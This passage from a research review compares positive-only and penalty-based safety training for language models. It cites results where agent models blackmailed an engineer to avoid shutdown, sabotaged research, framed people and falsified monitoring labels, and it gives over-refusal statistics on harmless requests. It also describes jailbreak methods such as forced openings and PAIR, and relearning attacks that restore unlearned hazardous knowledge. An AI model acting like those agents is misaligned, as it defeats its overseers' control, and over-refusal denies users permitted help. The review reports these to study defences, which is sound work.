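The argument also treats a prohibition and a penalty as the same thing. A developer can enforce a prohibition with positive-only training by discarding every answer that breaks it and training the model on the rest, as RAFT does with wrong answers. One of Cheng's main examples is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. The first stage is positive-only, because it fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model judges which of two answers is better. Constitutional AI's success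 may show that written rules are useful, but it is not evidence for negative gradients.

Cheng predicts that more capable models have learned more about what to leave out, and so give shorter and denser answers. Tang and colleagues found that penalties made answers longer and rewards made them shorter, which suggests the opposite. Their experiments test the prediction only indirectly, because they studied mathematical reasoning and Cheng's prediction compares models of different ability.

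The idea that bad examples can be more trustworthy than good ones has better support. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checkers that can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that fails a test is faulty, but one that passes may still contain a mistake. Rewarding everything that passes can teach a model to exploit gaps in the checker, so the method trains the model only on reliable failures. The paper acknowledges that this makes bad answers less likely without specifying which answers should become more likely instead.

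Many safety filters are one-sided in the same way. An answer that a filter doesn't flag may still be harmful, which is a good reason not to reward every unflagged answer. But safety training has an advantage over mathematics, because a developer can write a plain refusal and be confident that it is harmless without having to solve a problem. Developers therefore rarely have to choose between reliable penalties and unreliable rewards.

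### From wrong answers to harmful ones

At the starting model's accuracy on MATH, about 3,000 of the 8,192 answers in each of Zhu and colleagues' batches would have been wrong. But most batches would contain no example of a very rare harm, so penalties-only training would have nothing to learn from in them. The mathematics results are therefore more relevant to faults a model shows often, such as making up references, than to rare and serious harms.

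Checking is also easier in mathematics, where a rule compares the final answer with the known one. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a reward model scores answers, the same answer can earn a reward in one batch and a penalty in another, because trainers usually subtract the batch average from each score. The clean division between right and wrong may not hold when a model grades harmfulness on a scale.

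Penalties preserve variety in a model's answers. Researchers treat this as a benefit in mathematics, where one correct answer in 256 tries counts as a success. The same variety can be a safety risk, because an attacker who can ask 256 times needs only one harmful answer.

The main weakness of rewards-only training, that it can make rare answers even rarer, could help suppress harmful behaviour. On MATH, it raised the share of problems with no correct answer in 256 tries from 3.1% to 8.8%, because correct answers to some problems had become too rare to find. The same effect would be useful on a prompt where the model usually refuses and only rarely gives a harmful answer. But it would be dangerous where the model usually complies, because training could then settle on the harmful answer. The mathematics results don't show which would happen on a given prompt.

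Those results also leave out the rarest outputs. When Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math, they sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held up to 5% of the probability. These settings suit a test of mathematical ability, but they can hide the answers that matter when measuring a rare harm.

Finally, the questions in a mathematics test are fixed, whereas an attacker can keep trying new phrasings until one works.

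## Testing whether safety training holds

Safety tests have to cover people who are trying to make a model fail as well as people who are not. No single number does this, so testers usually report several:

- **Refusals of plain requests.** This is the share of openly harmful requests that the model declines when nobody disguises them.
- **Attack success rate by kind of attack.** Common kinds are handwritten jailbreak prompts, automated searches that use the model's own gradients or probabilities, a second language model that keeps rewriting the request, and *forced openings*, in which the attacker makes the answer begin as if the model had agreed.
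- **Likelihood of a fixed harmful answer.** Testers usually report this as perplexity. It can reveal changes in answers too rare to turn up in a sample, but it covers only the text they chose.
- **Refusals of harmless requests.** The hardest cases look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Testers need to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on plain harmful requests alone. They also need to report results for each kind of attack separately, because an attacker will use whichever works best and an average would hide how often that attack succeeds.

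### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in n tries. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

No failures in 10,000 tries means a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a service that received a million such requests a day would give 300 harmful answers a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tries without a failure.

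The bound assumes that each try uses a request drawn independently from the kind the claim covers. Sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests gives 10,000 tries but tests only 100 requests. Up to 3% of similar requests could still get a harmful answer every time. The bound also doesn't cover a deliberate search for failures, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Finally, it assumes that the judge detects every harmful answer. If the judge detects only 90% of them, the limit rises to 3.3 in 10,000.

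### Training on refusals or penalising harmful answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models from their perplexity experiment under attack. The 100 harmful requests in the training data came from the HarmBench benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and a Llama model with its safety training removed wrote the harmful answers. The training data contained no jailbreak prompts. The comparison model was trained only on the harmless conversations, which may have weakened its original safety training.

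The first table gives attack success rates for Mistral-7B on the 100 training requests. GCG is a gradient-based search, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite requests. The last column shows how often the model refused the 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests in a test called XSTest.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Plain | Handwritten | GCG | PAIR | Forced opening | Harmless refused |
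|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 63% | 73.2% | 83% | 74% | 96% | 2.8% |
| Refusals | 25% | 23.2% | 82% | 63% | 86% | 5.6% |
| DPO, larger β | 0% | 6.9% | 18% | 34% | 0% | 17.6% |
| DPO, smaller β | 0% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 0% | 24.4% |
| RMU | 1% | 9.7% | 19% | 42% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 5.3% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 1.5% | 2% | 17% | 0% | 7.2% |

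Llama-3.1-8B started with fewer failures on plain requests, and refusal training helped it less.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | Handwritten | GCG | PAIR | Forced opening | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 20% | 65.4% | 55% | 67% | 91% | 4.0% |
| Refusals | 16% | 56.0% | 72% | 66% | 93% | 4.4% |
| DPO, larger β | 0% | 22.2% | 20% | 55% | 9% | 8.8% |
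| DPO, smaller β | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 35.6% |
| RMU | 0% | 0.1% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 4.0% | 1% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.1% | 4% | 14% | 0% | 29.6% |

The forced openings gave the clearest evidence that harmful behaviour remained after refusal training. They still worked 86% of the time on Mistral and 93% on Llama, compared with 0–1% and 0–9% for the methods that pushed harmful answers down. This fits the perplexity results, which suggested that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins.

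On Mistral, refusal training raised the perplexity of harmful answers only from 1.96 to 2.12, but this made one exact 200-token answer about six million times less likely. The attacks still worked because a model can word the same help in many ways, so any one wording can become far rarer without the behaviour becoming much rarer.

Much larger rises in perplexity went with fewer successful attacks, but only up to a point. On Llama, DPO with the larger β raised perplexity only to 2.71, and PAIR still succeeded 55% of the time. With the smaller β, perplexity passed a million and PAIR's success rate fell to 8%. But on Mistral, Safe Unlearning raised perplexity to about 40 times the level circuit breakers did, and PAIR succeeded about as often against both.

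The penalties also worked on 100 requests that were not in the training data. Forced openings succeeded on 0–3% of these for Mistral and 0–12% for Llama, compared with 85% and 88% after refusal training. PAIR remained the most successful attack against nearly every penalty method. It succeeded on 19–52% for Mistral and 7–48% for Llama, compared with 65% and 69% after refusal training.

With 100 requests, a result of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, so the small differences between penalty methods are uncertain. The figures for handwritten jailbreaks average over ten prompts per request, which understates the risk from someone who tries several. After Safe Unlearning, Mistral failed on 17 of the 1,000 new combinations of request and prompt, or 1.7%. If each failure involved a different request, someone who tried all ten prompts would succeed on 17% of requests.

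Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by looking at the models' hidden states. A jailbreak prompt moves a harmful request far from its plain version, so a model that has learned to refuse the plain version may not recognise the disguised one. The harmful answers, however, resemble one another whatever prompt produced them, so penalising some lowers the probability of others. In one answer to a new request, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 51% to about 0.004%. The effect also depended on context, as the common opening word "Here" almost disappeared from harmful answers but kept a 93% probability in an answer about business etiquette.

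The experiment doesn't show that penalties work well alone, because DPO and Safe Unlearning also trained on refusals. When the researchers trained Safe Unlearning without refusals, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Circuit breakers, which have no refusal term, produced nonsense more often than Safe Unlearning, and an attack success rate counts nonsense as safe. Here DPO did not cause the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues observed, probably because every training pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

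The comparison also put refusal training at a disadvantage, because the training data included refusals only of plain requests. A developer who has jailbreak prompts can train the model to refuse those too.

### Harms that penalties miss

Many of PAIR's successes involved open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article that downplays a genocide. Two such articles can use different arguments, whereas two sets of bomb-making instructions share most of their steps. Penalising a few examples therefore covers less of the harmful output for open-ended requests than for requests like bomb-making instructions.

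Zhang and colleagues found two other weak areas when they attacked a Llama model trained with Safe Unlearning, using 240 questions from 16 risk categories. The first was subtle harm, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality in a way that produces biased results. The second was harm that depends on context or policy. For example, building a chemical sprayer can be ordinary farm work or part of an attack, and the text may look the same in both cases. Each category had only 15 questions, so the individual rates are rough, but the difficulty is general because penalising bad outputs and training refusals both require a clear way to identify which text is bad.

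### Refusing harmless requests

The most effective treatments for Llama differed in how often they made it refuse harmless requests. With the smaller β, DPO made it refuse 35.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, and Safe Unlearning made it refuse 29.6%. Circuit breakers blocked about as many attacks, but the refusal rate was only 5.2%, close to the 4.4% for refusal training. Training can therefore push harmful answers down without causing a high rate of unnecessary refusals.

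XSTest is deliberately difficult. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless questions on subjects related to the penalised answers, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. The training left most of the related knowledge intact but made Llama more likely to refuse questions with suspicious wording.

Positive-only training causes unnecessary refusals too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests, without penalising anything. The models' refusal rates rose together for harmful requests and for harmless ones that resembled them. Partway through training, even a question about how hurricanes form had about a 10% chance of being refused.

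The paper's remedy is to add a stage before refusal training that pushes apart the model's hidden states for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, so that learning to refuse the harmful requests affects the harmless ones less. The table compares this with a simpler remedy, adding harmless look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. OR-Bench is a set of 1,319 harmless requests that look harmful, none of which the researchers used in training.

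| Model and training | OR-Bench requests answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusals only | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless examples added | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separation stage first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals only | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless examples added | 59% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, separation stage first | 85% | 91% |

The separation stage had some drawbacks. An automatic judge preferred these models' ordinary answers to those of the refusals-only versions only about 46% of the time, and some knowledge scores fell. The researchers did not test the models against adaptive attacks, so the figures for harmful requests cannot be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues.

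### Training refusals on the attacks themselves

Refusal training does much better when it includes jailbreak prompts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a model's own good behaviour as the example to copy:

1. Give the model a plain harmful request and save its answer.
2. Put the same request inside a jailbreak prompt.
3. Keep the example only if the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one.
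4. Fine-tune the model to give its saved refusal in response to the disguised request.

This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. All the weights are positive. The researchers also ran DPO on the same prompts, with the saved refusal as the preferred answer and the model's harmful answer as the rejected one. The two methods differ mainly in the penalty, so this comparison is one of the closest available tests of what a penalty adds in safety training.

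The table gives the attack success rate on ClearHarm (harmful requests combined with jailbreaks) and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that each model answered. Each cell lists the figures for the model before training, with consistency training and with DPO, in that order.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% or 2.2% | 95.2% → 92.2% or 88.6% |
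| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% or 1.8% | 93.3% → 90.5% or 88.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% or 20.8% | 98.1% → 92.4% or 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% or 5.6% | 97.1% → 89.4% or 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% or 3.5% | 98.1% → 73.1% or 63.8% |

Positive-only training achieved most of the reduction on every model. The penalty clearly helped on the two Gemma 3 models and made little difference on the others. DPO models answered fewer harmless prompts in all five cases, but with only 105 such prompts, most of the gaps are within the margin of error. On XSTest, Gemini answered slightly more harmless requests after DPO than after consistency training.

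Irpan and colleagues also tried a version of NPO without safe answers, but they could not get it to work well even after much tuning and left it out. This is consistent with the nonsense output that Zhang and colleagues saw when they removed the refusals from their own NPO-style method.

The jailbreak results only partly support the researchers' argument that a model's fresh answers are better training targets than answers from an older model. Refusals from the previous Gemini model reduced attack success less than fresh ones did, to 11.2%, but the model then answered 87.5% of the harmless prompts instead of 73.1%. On Gemma 3 4B, older refusals reduced attack success to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for fresh ones. Training on the attacks seems to matter more than the age of the refusals.

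Consistency training can only extend behaviour the model already has. If the model answers the plain request harmfully, the method would teach it to do so everywhere, so step 3 filters the examples. The tests used fixed sets of prompts, some with jailbreaks from training, and did not include forced openings, so they don't show whether consistency training fixes the main weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in refusal training.

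In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) searched for new attacks throughout training. Their method starts with 200 jailbreak templates, finds prompts the current model fails to refuse and creates variations on them. It then trains the parts of the network that contribute most to the failures. This training raises the likelihood of a refusal, moves the hidden states towards those of safe behaviour and includes ordinary text. The researchers call the method unlearning, but its loss has no term that lowers the likelihood of a harmful answer.

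The researchers compared JPU with two penalty-style methods and with a form of refusal training on attack prompts. The figures below are percentages. The mixed test combines prompts from six jailbreak methods.

| Training | GCG, Llama-2-7B | Mixed, Llama-2-7B | Mixed, Llama-3-8B | Harmless refused, Llama-2-7B | Harmless refused, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.5 | 21.2 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
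| Refusals of attack prompts | 2.3 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 36.4 | 6.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4 | 13.5 | 15.7 | 27.8 | 5.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 4.8 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 29.8 | 5.6 |
| JPU | 0.6 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 1.6 |

Once the training data included attack prompts, refusal training blocked about as many attacks as the penalty methods but caused more unnecessary refusals. JPU did better on both measures. Its advantage on the mixed test is probably somewhat inflated, because its training prompts and that test drew on the same 50 harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, at least 12% of the mixed attacks still worked against every method. In a separate test, a version with a fixed set of attack prompts was consistently weaker than one that kept finding new prompts, even when the fixed set was varied.

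### Adjusting the two halves of DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the penalty but varied its strength from pair to pair. For each answer, they measured *mutual information*, which is how much the request reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write. They treated a high value as a sign that the model already understands the answer well and may overfit to it. Their method, B-DPO, puts less weight on that answer and more on the other.

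If I⁺ and I⁻ are the mutual information for the preferred and rejected answers, the weights are

w⁺ = 2(I⁻)^α / [(I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α] and w⁻ = 2(I⁺)^α / [(I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α]

The researchers set α to 1.5, so when I⁺ is twice I⁻, the weight on the preferred answer is 0.52 and the penalty weight is 1.48. Models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe answer on harmful requests, so B-DPO usually strengthens the penalty for those requests.

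They trained three models on 20,000 pairs, half of them for harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer.

| Model and test | Before training | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, plain requests | 19% | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen2-7B, PAIR | 42% | 24% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B, plain requests | 53% | 30% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 68% | 28% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B, plain requests | 32% | 21% | 14% |
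| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 56% | 44% | 42% |

B-DPO did best every time, but the PAIR test used only 50 requests, so its lead over DPO there was between one and four requests. Penalising rejected answers also sometimes raised the failure rate. On prompts found by a gradient-based search, ordinary DPO raised Mistral's failure rate from 23% to 35%. Under PAIR, two other preference methods that penalise rejected answers, CPO and SimPO, raised Mistral's failure rate from 68% to 80% and 88% respectively.

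The study did not include a positive-only method. It also used only the harmful half of XSTest, so the results don't show how much of B-DPO's improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has more room to work out what a suspicious request is for. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to reason this way with a method called TARS. They briefly fine-tuned it on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, then trained it with GRPO, using eight samples per prompt.

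For harmful requests, the reward depended on an automatic harm score between 0 and 1. An answer scoring below 0.1 received a reward of 1, and any other answer received 1 minus its score. If seven answers to a harmful request are refusals and one has a harm score of 0.4, the harmful answer receives only 0.6 and GRPO penalises it. A second reward model graded the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests.

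When trained on harmful requests alone, the model soon earned nearly the maximum reward, stopped reasoning and refused harmless requests as well. Adding harmless and ambiguous requests prevented this. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests from 10% to 90% and measured the trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals. Averaged over four kinds of attack, TARS had a better trade-off than supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning.

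When the model finished its reasoning properly, TARS resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks and supervised training resisted 73.0%. Against GCG, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%, but GCG often disrupted the reasoning, and only 69% of TARS's answers had a properly finished reasoning section. The model reasoned longer about less obvious cases, averaging 457 tokens for requests for professional advice and 290 for hate speech.

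The results favour reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate the effect of penalties, because the supervised model copied a larger model's answers while the TARS model learned from its own. A fairer positive-only comparison would have been to train the model on its own highest-scoring samples, as RAFT does in mathematics. DPO also penalises bad answers but, like supervised training, did worse than TARS. Reinforcement learning without reasoning beat supervised training with reasoning, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the model learning from its own graded samples.

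### Training far from the test

The strongest evidence for positive-only training concerns a model's own conduct rather than jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to stop this by further training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. They measured how often the models used blackmail, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime.

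The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 only on responses in which it behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then asked the model to consider its ethical obligations while it wrote the training responses and removed that instruction before training. Finally, they tried conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

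| Training examples for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every weight in these runs was positive, so it was the content of the good examples that reduced misbehaviour. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to follow its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

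Training on the advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, where training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. A low rate of misbehaviour in scenarios like those used in training is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

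Kutasov and colleagues suspected that models in unfamiliar situations fall back on what they learned about AI characters from ordinary text, including science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They therefore trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, and then on ordinary conversations. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Larger collections of documents reduced it further, up to the largest tested, about 350 million tokens.

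The improvement persisted when the researchers continued training a Haiku-sized model with reinforcement learning on harmlessness. In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools to harmful chat requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent scenarios improved faster than it did with the plain requests.

These experiments didn't include a penalty method, so they show that positive-only training can suppress misbehaviour, but not that it works better than penalties. The misbehaviour was also common at the start, and nobody was attacking the models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the training would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. They also say Opus 4.5's 0% score on the blackmail tests doesn't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test.

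Current models still fail in some new situations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems and coached whistleblowers.

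## Testing whether a model has unlearned something

Developers use unlearning when refusals are not enough, for example before releasing a model's weights for anyone to download and retrain. Unlearning is the hardest case for positive-only training because the unwanted material is already in the weights and no term in the loss acts on it directly.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for success. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and the developer had trained the model and unlearned the fact in the same way, the final weights should look no different, apart from chance. In symbols,

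I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the final weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can compute it for a full-sized model, so testers try to get the answer out instead.

### What each test can miss

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Asks for the fact in familiar wording | Other wordings |
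| Paraphrases | Changes the wording, language or question format | Answers that only an unusual prompt brings out |
| Extraction | Tries jailbreaks, draws many samples or alters the model's hidden states | Attacks that the tester did not try |
| Relearning | Trains briefly on some of the forgotten material | Knowledge that returns only with other training settings |
| Retraining on other facts | Trains on part of the forgotten material and tests the rest | Facts that the model hides one by one |

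A model can pass the tests near the top of the table and fail those further down. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls its method's forgetting irreversible, even under adversarial variants of harmful prompts. Even strong resistance to prompts can't establish that forgetting is irreversible, because someone with the weights can train the behaviour back in.

Perplexity on a fixed text is even weaker evidence of unlearning. Suppose a model can state a fact in 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.05%, and so states the fact half the time. If training makes one wording a million times rarer, the total falls only from 50% to 49.95%. Training on one wording usually affects similar ones too, but a tester who measures only one wording can't tell how much the others changed. Zhang and colleagues tested Mistral on 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Safe Unlearning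 raised the model's perplexity on prepared harmful answers from 1.84 to about 760,000, but the PAIR attack still got harmful answers to 26% of the requests.

A model can also beat chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Many unlearning studies use *WMDP* (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions on subjects related to dangerous knowledge. Guessing at random gives 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested models without showing them the choices. A score far below 25% would be suspicious too, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer can still recognise it.

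A model can also deduce a removed fact from other facts it retains. For example, it can work out who someone's grandmother is from the identities of the person's father and the father's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that removing one such fact can require removing more than ten others. It tested four unlearning methods on four models with 55 target facts. No method both scored 80% on removing the connected facts and kept 80% accuracy on the rest.

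### Replacing an answer or penalising it

Positive-only unlearning trains the model to give a substitute response, which can be "I don't know", a wrong answer or generic text. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) used generic text. As Deeb and Roger describe it, the method estimates what the model would have written if it had never trained on Harry Potter material, then trains the model on that estimate. Later tests recovered the information in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions.

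Deeb and Roger wrote a plain statement of every incorrect option for each multiple-choice question and trained the model on those statements, all with positive weight in the loss. A model that fitted the statements perfectly would give each of the three wrong options a third of the probability and the right one none. But the method lowered accuracy on the questions less than RMU or gradient ascent did, when all three had to preserve at least 95% of the model's accuracy on other material.

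Penalising an answer does not specify what the model should say instead. Even so, when Wang and colleagues trained models with NPO on *TOFU*, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the models moved steadily towards particular answers.

Recent methods often combine a penalty with training on target answers. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) does this with target answers that include reasoning. On the WMDP biology questions, the full method scored 7.0 for unlearning. It scored 4.3 without the penalty and close to zero without the target answers. The penalty clearly helped here, but the target answers mattered more. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their models produced nonsense when training included no refusals.

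### How quickly the knowledge comes back

A relearning test can mislead if the extra training teaches the forgotten facts again. Deeb and Roger designed theirs to avoid this:

1. They divided each set of facts into five parts, chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others.
2. They unlearned all five parts.
3. They retrained the model on four parts, or 628 questions.
4. They tested it on the 157 questions in the fifth part, which the retraining had not covered.

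If accuracy on the fifth part rises, the model must have kept those facts. The main measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% after gradient ascent, RMU or training on wrong answers. Guessing accounts for some of this. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly four-fifths of the original accuracy above chance. Most of the knowledge still returned, whether training had penalised the right answer or only rewarded wrong ones. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back much of the unlearned knowledge.

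The result was different for facts that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, which were random birthdays for invented people. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, although it was still high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the low rates are close to what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so success on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

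They also checked whether the test could detect facts that had been deliberately hidden. They taught the birthdays using only the first half of the network's layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half, so the facts were still in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

Most of the more recent tests indicate that the knowledge survives. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. Unrelated examples couldn't have taught the model those abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of relearning raised an RMU model's WMDP accuracy by 27 percentage points.

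*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted how many training steps a model needed to score above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The table shows results for two of the paper's learning rates. All the models except the last are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Steps to pass 60%, lower rate | Steps to pass 60%, higher rate |
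|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with protection against small weight changes | 28% | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training | 23% | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

The model without unlearning also improved, from 48% to over 60%, so part of the gain in every row is probably new learning. The number of extra steps that unlearning added, only 10 to 53, is more informative than the gain. A much lower learning rate weakened the attack, and neither RMU nor NPO passed 60% in 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a higher rate.

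According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, small changes to a model's weights are enough to reverse unlearning done with ordinary NPO. The protected version of NPO therefore trains against the worst small change at each step. In Rosati and colleagues' test, it delayed relearning by only 3 steps at the lower rate and 17 at the higher one.

A failed relearning attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since the attack may be too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that relearning on TOFU worked best with the forgotten examples themselves, while indirect substitutes recovered much less. Relearning with one common optimiser recovered nothing from any model, and another optimiser ruined every model. These differences make small tests hard to interpret. The combined method in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* lost less than half a point of its 7.0 score after relearning,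 but the attacks used only 5 or 15 examples.

A damaged model can also look robust. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that some models regained little because their general behaviour had collapsed. Comparing gains is unreliable when models start from different scores, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared versions that had forgotten equally well and had similar losses on ordinary text. In that comparison, its method, which changes the less prominent parts of the hidden states as well as the more prominent ones, still reduced what Deeb and Roger's attack could recover.

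A method can even block relearning without removing anything. Rosati and colleagues' own method multiplies some of the numbers that determine how strongly the network's layers amplify their input, then adds layers that cancel the effect. The outputs hardly change, but with a large enough multiplier, training ruined the model at every learning rate they tried. They also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this by splitting the altered layers into several smaller steps, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model.

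The evidence suggests that penalising an answer and training on a substitute both mostly hide pretrained knowledge. The choice between them affects how thoroughly a model stops giving the answer, but neither reliably removes it from the model's existing weights.

### Imitation in fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested substitute answers under the best possible conditions. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. The English-only model had never learned Korean, so its outputs were ideal substitutes. They then trained the bilingual model to copy those outputs on text in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

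This kind of copying is called *distillation*. It is positive-only because every weight on the student's log-likelihood is one of the teacher's probabilities, which are never negative. Judged by the student's outputs alone, it had worked perfectly. But when the researchers trained the models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. Matching the outputs of a model that had never learned Korean had not removed what the old weights contained.

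The researchers then repeated the distillation with a randomly initialised student, which relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two distillations used the same loss and differed only in the student's starting weights. A new model learns what its training signal contains, and here the signal contained almost no Korean. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Positive-only training adds what the examples show and does little to anything else, which is largely why it can keep a capability out of a new model but fails to remove one from a trained model.

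A developer usually has no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also used unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed the unwanted ability with gradient ascent, RMU or training towards uniform guesses, then distilled the result into fresh weights. This slowed relearning in every case. So a penalty can produce the teacher, and a student trained to imitate it can learn its behaviour without most of the hidden knowledge. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher was worse than the uniform-guess teacher, and its student was less robust. The RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uniform-guess teacher.

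Training a whole new model is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called *UNDO*, which damages the old weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · noise

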